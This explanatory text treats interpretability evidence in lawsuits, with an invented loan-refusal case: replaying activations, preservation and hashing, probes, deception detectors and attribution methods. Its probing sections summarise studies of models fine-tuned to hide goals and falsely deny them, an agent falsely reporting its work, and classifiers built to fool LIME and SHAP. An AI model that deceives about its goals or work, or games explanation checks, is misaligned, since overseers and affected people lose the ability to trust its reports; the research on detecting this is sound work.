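When requesting access to the model's activations, the applicant's lawyer should ask explicitly for permission to replace them, because an expert who can only read activations cannot use patching.

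Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, also sort investigations by access. A black-box investigator has only inputs and outputs. A grey-box investigator also has records of the system in use, such as prompts, logs and retrieved documents. Only a white-box investigator has the weights and training data. In their invented example, an AI assistant steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence, the firm can reconstruct part of what happened, and an outside regulator can show little more than that the behaviour occurred. They present their framework as a scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated on a body of real investigations.

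If the lender in the loan case rented the model, it would have the text and the developer would have the weights. The expert needs both to recreate the refusal, so a court order against only one company would not be enough.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that come onto the market or into service after December 9, 2026. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

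Article 10 gives the company a reason to comply. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But if the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them, especially because of technical complexity. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A claimant with a presumption could therefore win without an interpretability expert, while the company may want one to show that its model worked properly.

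The Directive would not help the loan applicant, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. An applicant in the EU would do better with data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had turned a woman down after an automated credit check, and the EU's Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of how the system had used her data. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the court or regulator, which then decides how much to pass on.

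### What a replay needs

After getting access, the expert replays the disputed run by feeding the recorded text of the incident back through the same weights to recalculate the activations.

The original activations no longer exist, and a party in discovery generally does not have to create new records. If the applicant demands "the activations", the responding party can answer that there are none. The applicant should instead ask to run a test on the weights, because Rule 34 allows a party to test electronic information as well as copy it.

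To make a replay possible, someone has to keep:

- the exact weights, including any changes from the lender's own training;
- the numerical precision, meaning how many bits the system used for each number;
- the full token sequence in its original order, including the output and any reasoning text that the system hid from users;
- the system prompt, which contains the lender's standing instructions to the model;
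- any text that the software retrieved from other documents, such as a lending policy;
- the results of any tools, such as a credit check; and
- any summary that replaced earlier text to save space.

A complete token sequence contains the last four items. But a log may hold only the user's messages and the replies the user received, so the applicant's lawyer should name each of the four in the request.

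The weights the lender used when it refused the loan may also differ from those produced by training. Staeves and colleagues point out that companies may compress a model or rewrite parts of its software when they deploy it. The expert needs the version the lender used for that decision.

### Why the recorded tokens are enough

It may seem that nobody can recreate a run in which the software chose words at random. But the randomness comes in only after the model has computed its activations. If $x_1,\dots,x_t$ are the tokens up to position $t$ and $W$ stands for the weights, the activations at that position are

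$$h_t = f_W(x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

and nothing on the right-hand side is random. The original run and the replay then go as follows:

1. In the original run, the model computes $h_t$ from the application. The software then draws "Refuse", and the log records it.
2. In the replay, the expert feeds in the same tokens, and the model computes $h_t$ again.
3. Where the original software drew the next token, the expert takes "Refuse" from the log. The model then computes the next position from the same text as before.

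In ordinary language models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later output does not change them. The expert can therefore replay the whole record in one pass. They do not need the random seed the software used, and need the temperature only to convert scores into probabilities.

A replay recovers the activations that produced the refusal, even if sampling again would pick a different token. Asking the model again would instead generate a new answer, which could be an approval.

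The expert needs the model's hidden reasoning text to replay the disputed decision. Suppose the lender's model writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before its decision and the software deletes them afterwards. The activations at "Refuse" depended on those tokens, so the expert can still run the loan application through the model but cannot reproduce the activations at the moment of decision.

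### What can still differ

Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the numbers just above 256 go up in steps of 2. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and the same happens when another 1 is added. If the computer adds the two 1s first, the total is 258. Chips usually add at a higher precision and round at the end, so real discrepancies are much smaller. But a different chip, or a different number of users' requests in the same batch, can change the order of the additions and so the last digits of the activations. The expert can replay the same record on several machines and report how much the results vary.

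Some models amplify such differences. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and a router sends each token to a few of them. If two sub-networks have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can send the token to the other one, whose output may be quite different. Some systems also limit how many tokens each sub-network can take at once, so the route can depend on what other customers were sending at that moment. A developer can solve this by logging the routes when the model first generates the output.

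Missing context is worse, because the replay can look perfect and still be wrong. Suppose the lender's software had given the model only a summary of the application, which said "supports family abroad" but left out the word "Manila". An expert who replays the original application would find activations about the Philippines that did not exist when the model refused the loan.

The expert can check the whole reconstruction by replaying many other logged decisions. If the recomputed refusal probabilities for 1,000 applications average 30%, the log should contain about 300 refusals. A count of 450 would suggest that the expert has the wrong weights, the wrong settings or incomplete text. At a temperature near zero, nearly every replayed decision should match its record.

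### What disappears first

Digital investigators collect the evidence that vanishes fastest before anything else. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this practice to AI systems, in order from the most to the least volatile:

1. the memory of the AI chips, which holds the activations;
2. the assembled context, meaning the full text given to the model;
3. network traffic and tool calls in transit;
4. the ordinary memory of the server;
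5. the logs;
6. the store of documents from which the system retrieves text;
7. saved records of an AI agent's actions, and its memory;
8. the weights; and
9. the training data and the history of how the developer made the model.

They observe that the most durable evidence often best explains a failure, but is usually out of reach for the people the failure harmed. They also consider recovering the first item a mostly unrealistic goal, since the next request can overwrite it. This loss matters less for interpretability, because an expert who has the context and the weights can recompute the activations. The context is therefore the most urgent thing to save. It is only a few kilobytes per application, so a lender can hardly object to the storage cost.

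A US company must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence once it expects a lawsuit. If it doesn't, and the lost evidence can't be replaced, Rule 37(e) allows the judge to order measures to cure the harm. The judge can tell the jury to assume the lost evidence was unfavorable to the company only if the company intended to deprive the other side of it. Routine deletion usually isn't done with that intent, so the applicant's lawyer should write to both companies immediately and list what they must keep.

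Outputs can be lost if a party delays in seeking them. Nearly a year after suing OpenAI, The New York Times learned that the company had not been preserving ChatGPT's output logs. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) describes the preservation order that followed in May 2025. The judge later ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million of the logs, and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that a district judge upheld the decision. Users were protected because identifying details were removed, the logs were kept under a protective order, and the sample was a small part of the tens of billions that existed. A lender's records of other applicants could go to an expert on similar terms.

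The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and providers to keep the logs, even before any dispute arises, although the Act's obligations apply in stages. A log that satisfies the Act may still be inadequate for a replay if it records that an event occurred but not the full text.

### Proving that it is the same model

The lender may have updated its model several times since the refusal. The expert can prove that the file under examination is the right one by using a hash, a short code that a standard program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the weights produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

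The developer has to compute the model file's hash at deployment, sign and date it, and record it in the log next to each decision, so that an expert can hash the file again years later and compare the two. Everyone who handles the file in between should record when they received it and what they did with it, which lawyers call the chain of custody. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) recommends hashing as more reliable than putting watermarks inside a model, because people can alter or forge watermarks.

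A matching hash proves only that two files are identical. If the lender computed its first hash a month after the refusal, the match does not show which model was running when it refused. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the field still needs model version attestation, a verifiable, dated record that ties a particular output to the model version, settings and retrieved text that produced it. A mismatch does not prove that the model behaves differently, because saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash.

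If the weights are gone, the expert can test a later version or train a replica to imitate the recorded decisions. Baggili and Behzadan warn that such replicas are only approximate and that investigators need a way to quantify the uncertainty. A replica can also reach the same decisions through different internal computations, so its activations are poor evidence of why the original model refused this applicant. If the lender kept enough logged decisions, those are better evidence than anything inside the replica.

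## Probing whether the model represents a fact

A successful replay gives the expert thousands of unlabelled numbers for each token at each layer. To test the representation claim, the expert has to find out whether those numbers carried the information that the applicant is of Filipino origin. Probing is the standard way to do this.

### How to build a probe

The expert runs the labelled applications through the model and saves the activations at one layer and one token from each run, which form a list of numbers $h$. A linear probe multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

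$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $w$ is the list of coefficients, called the weight vector (separate from the model's own weights), and $b$ is a constant. In an invented example, suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1. Coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1 then give a total of 1.5 and a probability of 82%.

A procedure called logistic regression finds $w$ and $b$. It looks for the values that make the known labels as probable as possible, which means minimising

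$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if text $i$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers usually add a penalty for large coefficients. The expert then chooses a threshold, and any text that scores above it is a hit.

Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, built a probe close to the one the loan case needs. They had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, write 270 introductions to research articles, half as a British academic and half as a Chinese one. They averaged the activations over each text, which gave 2,560 numbers per layer. They then trained the probe on 216 texts and held back the other 54 for testing. The held-out test is essential because a probe with 2,560 coefficients can fit almost any labelling of 216 texts perfectly, even a random one.

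The probe was most accurate at the 18th of 35 layers, where it scored 96.8% in cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the 216 texts and testing on the rest). It made no mistakes on the 54 held-out texts. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to 50%, and a classifier given only the words of the texts did no better than guessing. However, the prompts specified which nationality Gemma should adopt, while the loan model would have had to infer one.

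### Hits, false alarms and AUROC

Suppose the loan expert tests a probe on 1,000 new applications, 500 with the property and 500 without (all invented). The probe flags 475 of the first 500, so its true-positive rate, or sensitivity, is 95%. It also flags 5 of the other 500, a false-positive rate of 1%. Lowering the threshold would raise both rates.

Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

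A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect poorly at a strict threshold. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained a probe to recognise when an AI agent had made a false claim about its work. Its AUROC was 0.979, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive transcripts. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. The court therefore needs to know the detection rate at a stated false-positive rate, not only the AUROC.

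In that study, Google's Gemini wrote the transcripts, but the activations came from replaying them through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, so they are not direct evidence of what Gemini represented. An expert who can't get the weights of the lender's model and uses a public model instead would have the same problem.

### Choices the other side will attack

The labels deserve the most suspicion, because a probe learns whatever separates the two groups of training texts. If every Filipino applicant in the training set sends money abroad and nobody else does, the probe may detect sending money abroad rather than being Filipino.

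Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated how misleading this can be. In a simple game, a model must tell an ally a secret number, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the secret from conversations with allies, then applied it to conversations with rivals, in which the model lied every time. The AUROC was 0.006, almost perfectly backwards. One might conclude that the model had hidden the truth. But with allies, the true number and the number the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the training data could not settle which of them the probe would follow. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. (It also had about twice as many examples, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement.)

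The choice of layer is open to a different objection, because an expert who tries every layer and reports the best result is partly reporting luck. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, searched 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up a model's attention, for ones that arranged demographic groups the way the groups' survey answers do. Even with shuffled labels, the best head could reach a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 by chance. An expert can avoid this problem by choosing the layer on one set of texts and testing it once on another, as Jackson and colleagues did.

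A cross-examiner should probably spend more time on the texts used to train a probe than on the layer it reads. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to detect deception, using different settings. The instructions used to create the honest and deceptive examples explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The choice of layer explained 2.7%, although they compared only three layers, and the choice of tokens explained 0.6%.

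Token position can matter a great deal in a particular case. A probe is likely to find the Philippines at the token "Manila" in anyone's application, because the word itself names a Philippine city. The activations at "Decision:" are better evidence, since the model computes its answer from them. The expert should also fix the threshold before scoring the disputed application, because someone who has already seen a score of 0.81 can find a reason to set the threshold at 0.8.

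The last weak point is the difference between the training texts and the disputed text. When Jackson and colleagues trained probes on one family of prompts and tested them on another, accuracy was above 84% in five of six pairings but only 59% in the sixth. An ordinary held-out test may not reveal such a failure. Jayabahu compared two probes on the same model, both 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies. When rivals replaced the allies in the same conversations, one probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. The expert therefore needs test texts that resemble the disputed application, not just more texts from the training source.

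### Information the model carries but does not use

Even an accurate probe may not help the court determine why the model refused the loan, because models contain information that they don't use.

Researchers first worried about a related problem, that a probe might learn the task itself instead of reading out what the model represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task was weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Hewitt and Liang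 called the difference between the two scores selectivity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control is too unlike real language, because it gives a word such as "love" one fixed tag even though the word can be a noun or a verb. Researchers still use adapted versions. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control labels that depend only on a token's position, to check that a probe is not just recognising where in the text the activations came from. No control of this kind can establish that the model uses the information, because the researcher never changes anything in the model.

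Robbani did make such changes, using Mistral-7B to predict how different groups of Americans answer survey questions. The model's activations reflected real differences between the groups quite well, but replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved its predictions by less than 2% of their error. The clearest causal effect involved a type of group that the activations represented relatively poorly. An expert who assumed that the best-represented attribute mattered most would have been wrong about this model.

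Researchers now test for use by intervening in the computation. In steering, they add a direction to the activations, for example the probe's $w$, and see whether the output changes. In ablation, they remove whatever lies along that direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

After this, $w\cdot h'$ is zero for every text, so the probe gives the same output for all of them. A third test, patching, replaces activations with those from another run.

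*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) reports a steering test on clinical notes. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many components that are each meant to have one meaning, to find a component associated with Black patients. Adding this component made the model describe a patient as African American when the note didn't mention race. It also changed the model's prediction of whether the patient would become violent, and there was no sign of this effect in the model's written reasoning.

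Steering adds something to the activations that was not there before, so it shows only that a model can use race. An applicant needs evidence that the model did use race in a particular refusal, and for that the expert has to remove or replace what was already in the activations. If ablating a direction does not change the decision, the model may still have used race, because the same information may also lie along other directions. The direction that best detects a property may also differ from the one that controls behaviour, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports for deception.

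### Probes for deception

Deception is the most developed application of probes, and a litigant might want one to show that a model gave a reason it represented as false. The best-known design comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Natarajan and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Take a simple factual statement and put it in the model's mouth twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
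2. Cut off the last five tokens, so that the probe can't learn from whether the statement turns out to be true.
3. Train a logistic regression on the remaining activations to tell which instruction the model had received.
4. Score a new response by averaging over its tokens.

The probe worked well on situations quite unlike its training data, such as a model concealing insider trading, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole responses. With the error corrected, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. This is a good reason to give the other side's expert the code as well as the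 results.

Later studies found that transfer depends heavily on the kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.374 for the standard probe, worse than guessing, on questions where pressure led a model to contradict facts it knew. Training the probe with instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. Language seems to matter less. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies had a perfect AUROC in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

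Cooney and colleagues also fine-tuned models to have a secret, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny it. On these models, the standard probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. So the probe's scores still carried some information about lying, but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated lies from honest answers.

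The strongest results so far are from October 2026. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 kinds of source and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The probes had to distinguish a model's false denial of its own goal from an honest denial of a goal it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. On Chinese models' answers to politically sensitive questions, all four types of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 except on the smallest model.

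Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught 94% of its false denials. With a system prompt for a free-tier customer, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials, perhaps because the model represented itself as having no such goal in that role. An expert who replays an incident with the wrong system prompt could therefore get the opposite result. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of its possible answers. On the hidden goals, this method did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 versus 0.908. A judge could fairly ask why the expert needs the activations if token probabilities work about as well.

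All these figures depend on correct labels, and nobody can look up whether a model was lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give three reasons why labels go wrong:

- The behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have no idea what its owner believes.
- A model that follows an instruction to play a liar may not be trying to mislead anyone.
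- The prompt may change what the model takes to be true, so that its false statement is sincere.

Smith and colleagues give an example close to the loan case. Researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. Smith and colleagues could not say whether a deception detector should flag this, because the model might be hiding its reasons or might only have learned a habit of phrasing. The loan applicant can avoid this question, because the legal test for discrimination is whether national origin affected the decision. An expert who also alleges that the model lied has to support a harder claim for little gain.

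### What a hit is worth

Take the invented probe with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. A hit is 95 times as likely when the property is present as when it is absent. This number is the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{0.95}{0.01}=95$$

The chance that a hit is right also depends on the prior, which is how common or likely the property was before the test. That chance need not be 95% or 99%. The table applies the probe to 100,000 texts.

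| Prior | Correct hits | False hits | Share of hits that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 2 (even odds) | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |

An expert may give the likelihood ratio, along with the two error rates and a description of the test that produced them. The prior depends on the rest of the evidence, which is for the jury to weigh. An expert who testifies that the probe is "99% sure" has assumed even prior odds without any basis in the method, and Rule 702(d) is meant to prevent that kind of overreach. Showing the jury the whole table is safer than choosing a row for them.

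The likelihood ratio is uncertain. Five false alarms in 500 texts are compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 40 to 290. The detection rate and the false alarm rate must also use the same unit. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang and colleagues counted detections per transcript but false alarms per turn. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would become about 15% over a 16-turn transcript. With a detection rate of 18.9%, the likelihood ratio would then be about 1.3, whereas dividing the published figures would give 19.

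### A probe for national origin

The applicant's expert should label training applications by what the text reveals, not by each person's actual origin. If a Filipino applicant's application contains no hint of their origin, the model has nothing to infer it from, and including that application as a positive example would make the probe look insensitive.

*Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares prompts that state an identity, hint at it or leave it out, although it reads activations as text instead of using a probe. The loan expert could adapt this design by writing applications of all three kinds with the same debts and work histories. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) adds a "no information" category to its probes for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status, so that a probe doesn't have to assign a group when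 the model has inferred none. Its texts end with a sentence that prompts the model to guess the user's attribute. The loan expert should leave out any such sentence, because the lender's model did not receive one.

The value of the result will probably depend mainly on the comparison group. A 1% false-positive rate on ordinary applications is of little use because the disputed application, unlike ordinary ones, mentions Manila. Suppose the probe also flags 40% of applications that mention Manila but come from people of other origins. The likelihood ratio then falls from 95 to about 2.4, and a prior probability of 50% rises to only about 70%. The expert should therefore train and test the probe on many applications that mention Manila but come from people who aren't Filipino, and also on applications from Filipinos who never mention the Philippines.

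Even a clear hit at "Decision:" leaves the use claim open.

The lender's expert has the opposite difficulty. With the invented error rates, a negative result is about 20 times as likely when the property is absent as when it is present. That ratio holds only if the expert measured sensitivity on hints as faint as those in the disputed application. A different method might also find what the first one missed. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of mortgage decisions by language models, found no race-related components with sparse autoencoders, but steering showed that race could affect the decisions.

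## Attributing an output to parts of the input

While a probe looks for one property in the activations, attribution starts from an output, such as a refusal, and traces it back to the input text. The result is often a ranked list of words. Most attribution methods divide a total score among the parts of the input, but the legal question is usually what would have happened if one thing had been different. Lawyers will still be tempted to present the ranking as a list of reasons, because it looks a lot like one.

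### Two factors and four scores

Suppose the eight-month employment gap and the applicant's phrasing, including the sentence about Manila, can each raise the probability of "Refuse". The expert prepares four versions of the application, in which each factor is either kept or replaced with something neutral, and records a refusal score for each version. The scores here are invented.

| What the application contains | Refusal score |
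|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0.10 |
| The applicant's phrasing alone | 0.10 |
| The employment gap alone | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 |

The most direct method is occlusion, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes as masking or replacing each part of the text and measuring how much the output changes. Removing the phrasing from the full application lowers the score by 0.40, and removing the gap lowers it by 0.70. These drops add up to 1.10, but the two factors together raised the score by only 0.70. The phrasing affects the score only when the gap is also present, so its 0.40 is counted in both removals.

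### Gradients and integrated gradients

Occlusion takes one run of the model for each part of the text. Gradient methods get a number for every token from a single backward pass through the model, which calculates how fast the refusal score would change if the numbers representing each token changed slightly. A common version, input times gradient, multiplies each of these rates of change by the corresponding number in the token's representation.

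A slope describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can mislead when the model is nearly certain. With two possible answers and a temperature of 1, the slope of a probability $p$ with respect to the gap between the two scores is $p(1-p)$. This slope is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but about 0.01 at 99%. A factor that helped push the probability to 99% can therefore look unimportant just because the probability is already close to 100%.

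Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the slopes along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The four loan scores fit the function $f(a,b)=0.10+0.30b+0.40ab$, where $a$ is the phrasing and $b$ the gap, each from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). At the full application, the slopes are 0.40 for the phrasing and 0.70 for the gap, the same as the drops in score when each is removed. Along the path from the baseline, where $a=b=\alpha$, the slope for the phrasing is $0.40\alpha$, which averages 0.20, and the slope for the gap is $0.30+0.40\alpha$, which averages 0.50. Unlike the slopes at the full application, these averages add up to 0.70, the whole rise from the baseline.

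The intermediate points on that path don't correspond to any text a person could write. Software creates them by blending the numbers that represent a token such as "Manila" with those of a neutral token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of changing the input and the model's training covered changes of that kind. Training usually doesn't cover blended tokens, and it may not cover text with missing words either.

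### Shapley values, LIME and SHAP

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised his method in the early 1950s to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. Applied to a model, it adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages each factor's contributions. The loan example has two possible orders. If the phrasing comes first, it adds nothing and the gap then adds 0.70. If the gap comes first, it adds 0.30 and the phrasing then adds 0.40. The phrasing's share is the average of 0 and 0.40, which is 0.20, and the gap's is the average of 0.70 and 0.30, which is 0.50.

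For a set $N$ of $n$ factors, with $v(S)$ the score when only the factors in $S$ are present, the share of factor $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The shares match those from integrated gradients only because the function above interpolates between the four scores in a simple way. Real models are more complicated, so the two methods can give different shares.

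An application of 600 words has $2^{600}$ possible subsets, so software has to estimate each word's contribution. LIME runs the model on many versions of the text with random words removed, then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original. SHAP is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. One of them, KernelSHAP, works much like LIME but weights the versions so that the fitted coefficients approximate Shapley values.

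### Why a share does not answer the but-for question

Suppose the lender ran the model at a temperature near zero, so that any score above 0.5 means refusal. The full application scores 0.80 and the model refuses it. Without the phrasing, it scores 0.40 and the model approves it, so the phrasing was a but-for cause of the refusal. The gap was also a but-for cause. Yet the phrasing's Shapley share is only 0.20 of 0.70, or 29%, and the lender's lawyer could tell a jury that it was a minor factor. That would describe the Shapley division fairly but wrongly answer the legal question of whether the model would have refused the application without the phrasing.

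At a temperature of 1, if one holds the random draw fixed, the phrasing made the difference in exactly half of the refusals (0.40 out of 0.80), which is just short of "more likely than not". The expert can't get this figure from the share of 0.20 either.

The same shares can even go with opposite legal answers, as two more invented models show:

| | Neither | Phrasing alone | Gap alone | Both | Shapley share of each | Drop when one is removed |
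|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal needs both factors | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Either factor is enough | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0 |

The shares are identical in both rows, even though both factors are but-for causes in the top row and neither is in the bottom row. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) points out that the same happens with rules planted in language models, where Shapley values split the credit equally whether the rule uses "and" or "or".

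An expert can recover the missing information by also reporting the interaction, which is the score with both factors, minus the score with each alone, plus the score with neither. The interaction is +0.70 when refusal needs both factors, −0.70 when either is enough, and +0.40 in the original loan example. Delaunay's software identified all the two-word "and" rules this way. It identified only 82% of the two-word "or" rules until it measured in log-odds, a scale that doesn't flatten out near certainty. With only two factors, it is simpler to show the court the four scores.

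### How the baseline changes the result

The first set of shares used "no gap" as the baseline for work history. The applicant's expert could object that most people have some gap between jobs, and use a typical gap of four months as the baseline instead. Suppose that with a four-month gap, the model's score is 0.30 with neutral phrasing and 0.60 with the applicant's phrasing. The phrasing adds 0.30 or 0.40, depending on which is changed first, and the longer gap adds 0.20 or 0.10. The shares become 0.35 for the phrasing and 0.15 for the gap, so the ranking has reversed even though the model and the application are the same.

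The result also depends on how the expert divides the text. The form shows the gap through two dates, the end of one job and the start of the next, and hiding either date hides the gap. If the expert keeps the original baseline but treats the dates as separate factors, the phrasing's share falls from 0.20 to 0.13. Likewise, *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that merely grouping a value into ranges can make it look more or less important. An expert who wanted a particular answer could try several divisions and report only the one that produced it.

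The expert must also choose what to put in place of whatever is removed. The expert can draw replacements from all applicants, or only from applicants who resemble this one in every remaining respect. The second option keeps the combinations realistic, but according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), only the first guarantees a share of zero to something the model ignores. With the second, "Manila" could get a share because people who send money there tend to differ in some way that the model does use. Even after the expert chooses an option, a different random sample of replacements can produce a different explanation for the same applicant and model, according to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026).

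*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) proposes replacing the average baseline with one concrete comparison case. This suits discrimination law, which already compares the applicant with a similar person of another origin. A direct removal test also needs a comparison, but the legal claim largely determines which one.

### Failures found before language models took over

Many of the best-known criticisms come from work on image classifiers and tables of data. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check in which a model's learned weights are replaced with random ones and the attribution is calculated again. An attribution that barely changes can't be describing what the model learned. Some methods still fail this check. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16, an old image classifier, and found that one method, SplitLRP, ranked the pixels in almost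 exactly the same order as before, with a correlation of about 1.00.

The check is imperfect because some of the pattern in an attribution comes from the image itself and remains after the model's weights are randomised. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out a common similarity measure for this reason. A high similarity is therefore a warning, and the loan expert should at least check that the attribution doesn't also highlight the word "Manila" when the model's weights are random.

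*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a more general result about methods, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients, whose shares add up to the total and combine linearly across models. Under these methods, models that behave quite differently near the same input can receive identical attributions. For some questions, such as whether raising a value would help or hurt the applicant, the attribution alone is no better than a guess. The proof allows for very contrived models, but the table of "both needed" and "either is enough" shows that simple models can cause the same problem.

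*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof about correlated inputs. If equally good models can rank two inputs in opposite orders, no single ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and order every pair of inputs. This matters a lot if the expert has only a replica of the lender's model, but less if the expert has the actual weights, since the court is asking about one model. In either case, the other side can quote Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), who, in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, call the use of Shapley values to explain AI a prime example of "provable lack of rigor".

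A company could also design a model to mislead these methods. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when an input looked like one of the artificial variations that LIME and SHAP create, so the explanations pointed to the harmless rule. In *SHLIME* (2025), Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues repeated the experiment on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the bias substantially better. A simpler defence for the loan expert is to test the model on complete, realistic applications, which would be hard for it to distinguish from real ones.

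### Tests on language models

Delaunay's experiment is the most favourable to Shapley values. Delaunay used small language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, and instructed them to treat a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet". Delaunay then checked how many of the code words each method ranked at the top, counting only cases where the model had obeyed the rule.

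| Rule | Removing one word at a time | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three | 64% | 57% | 100% |

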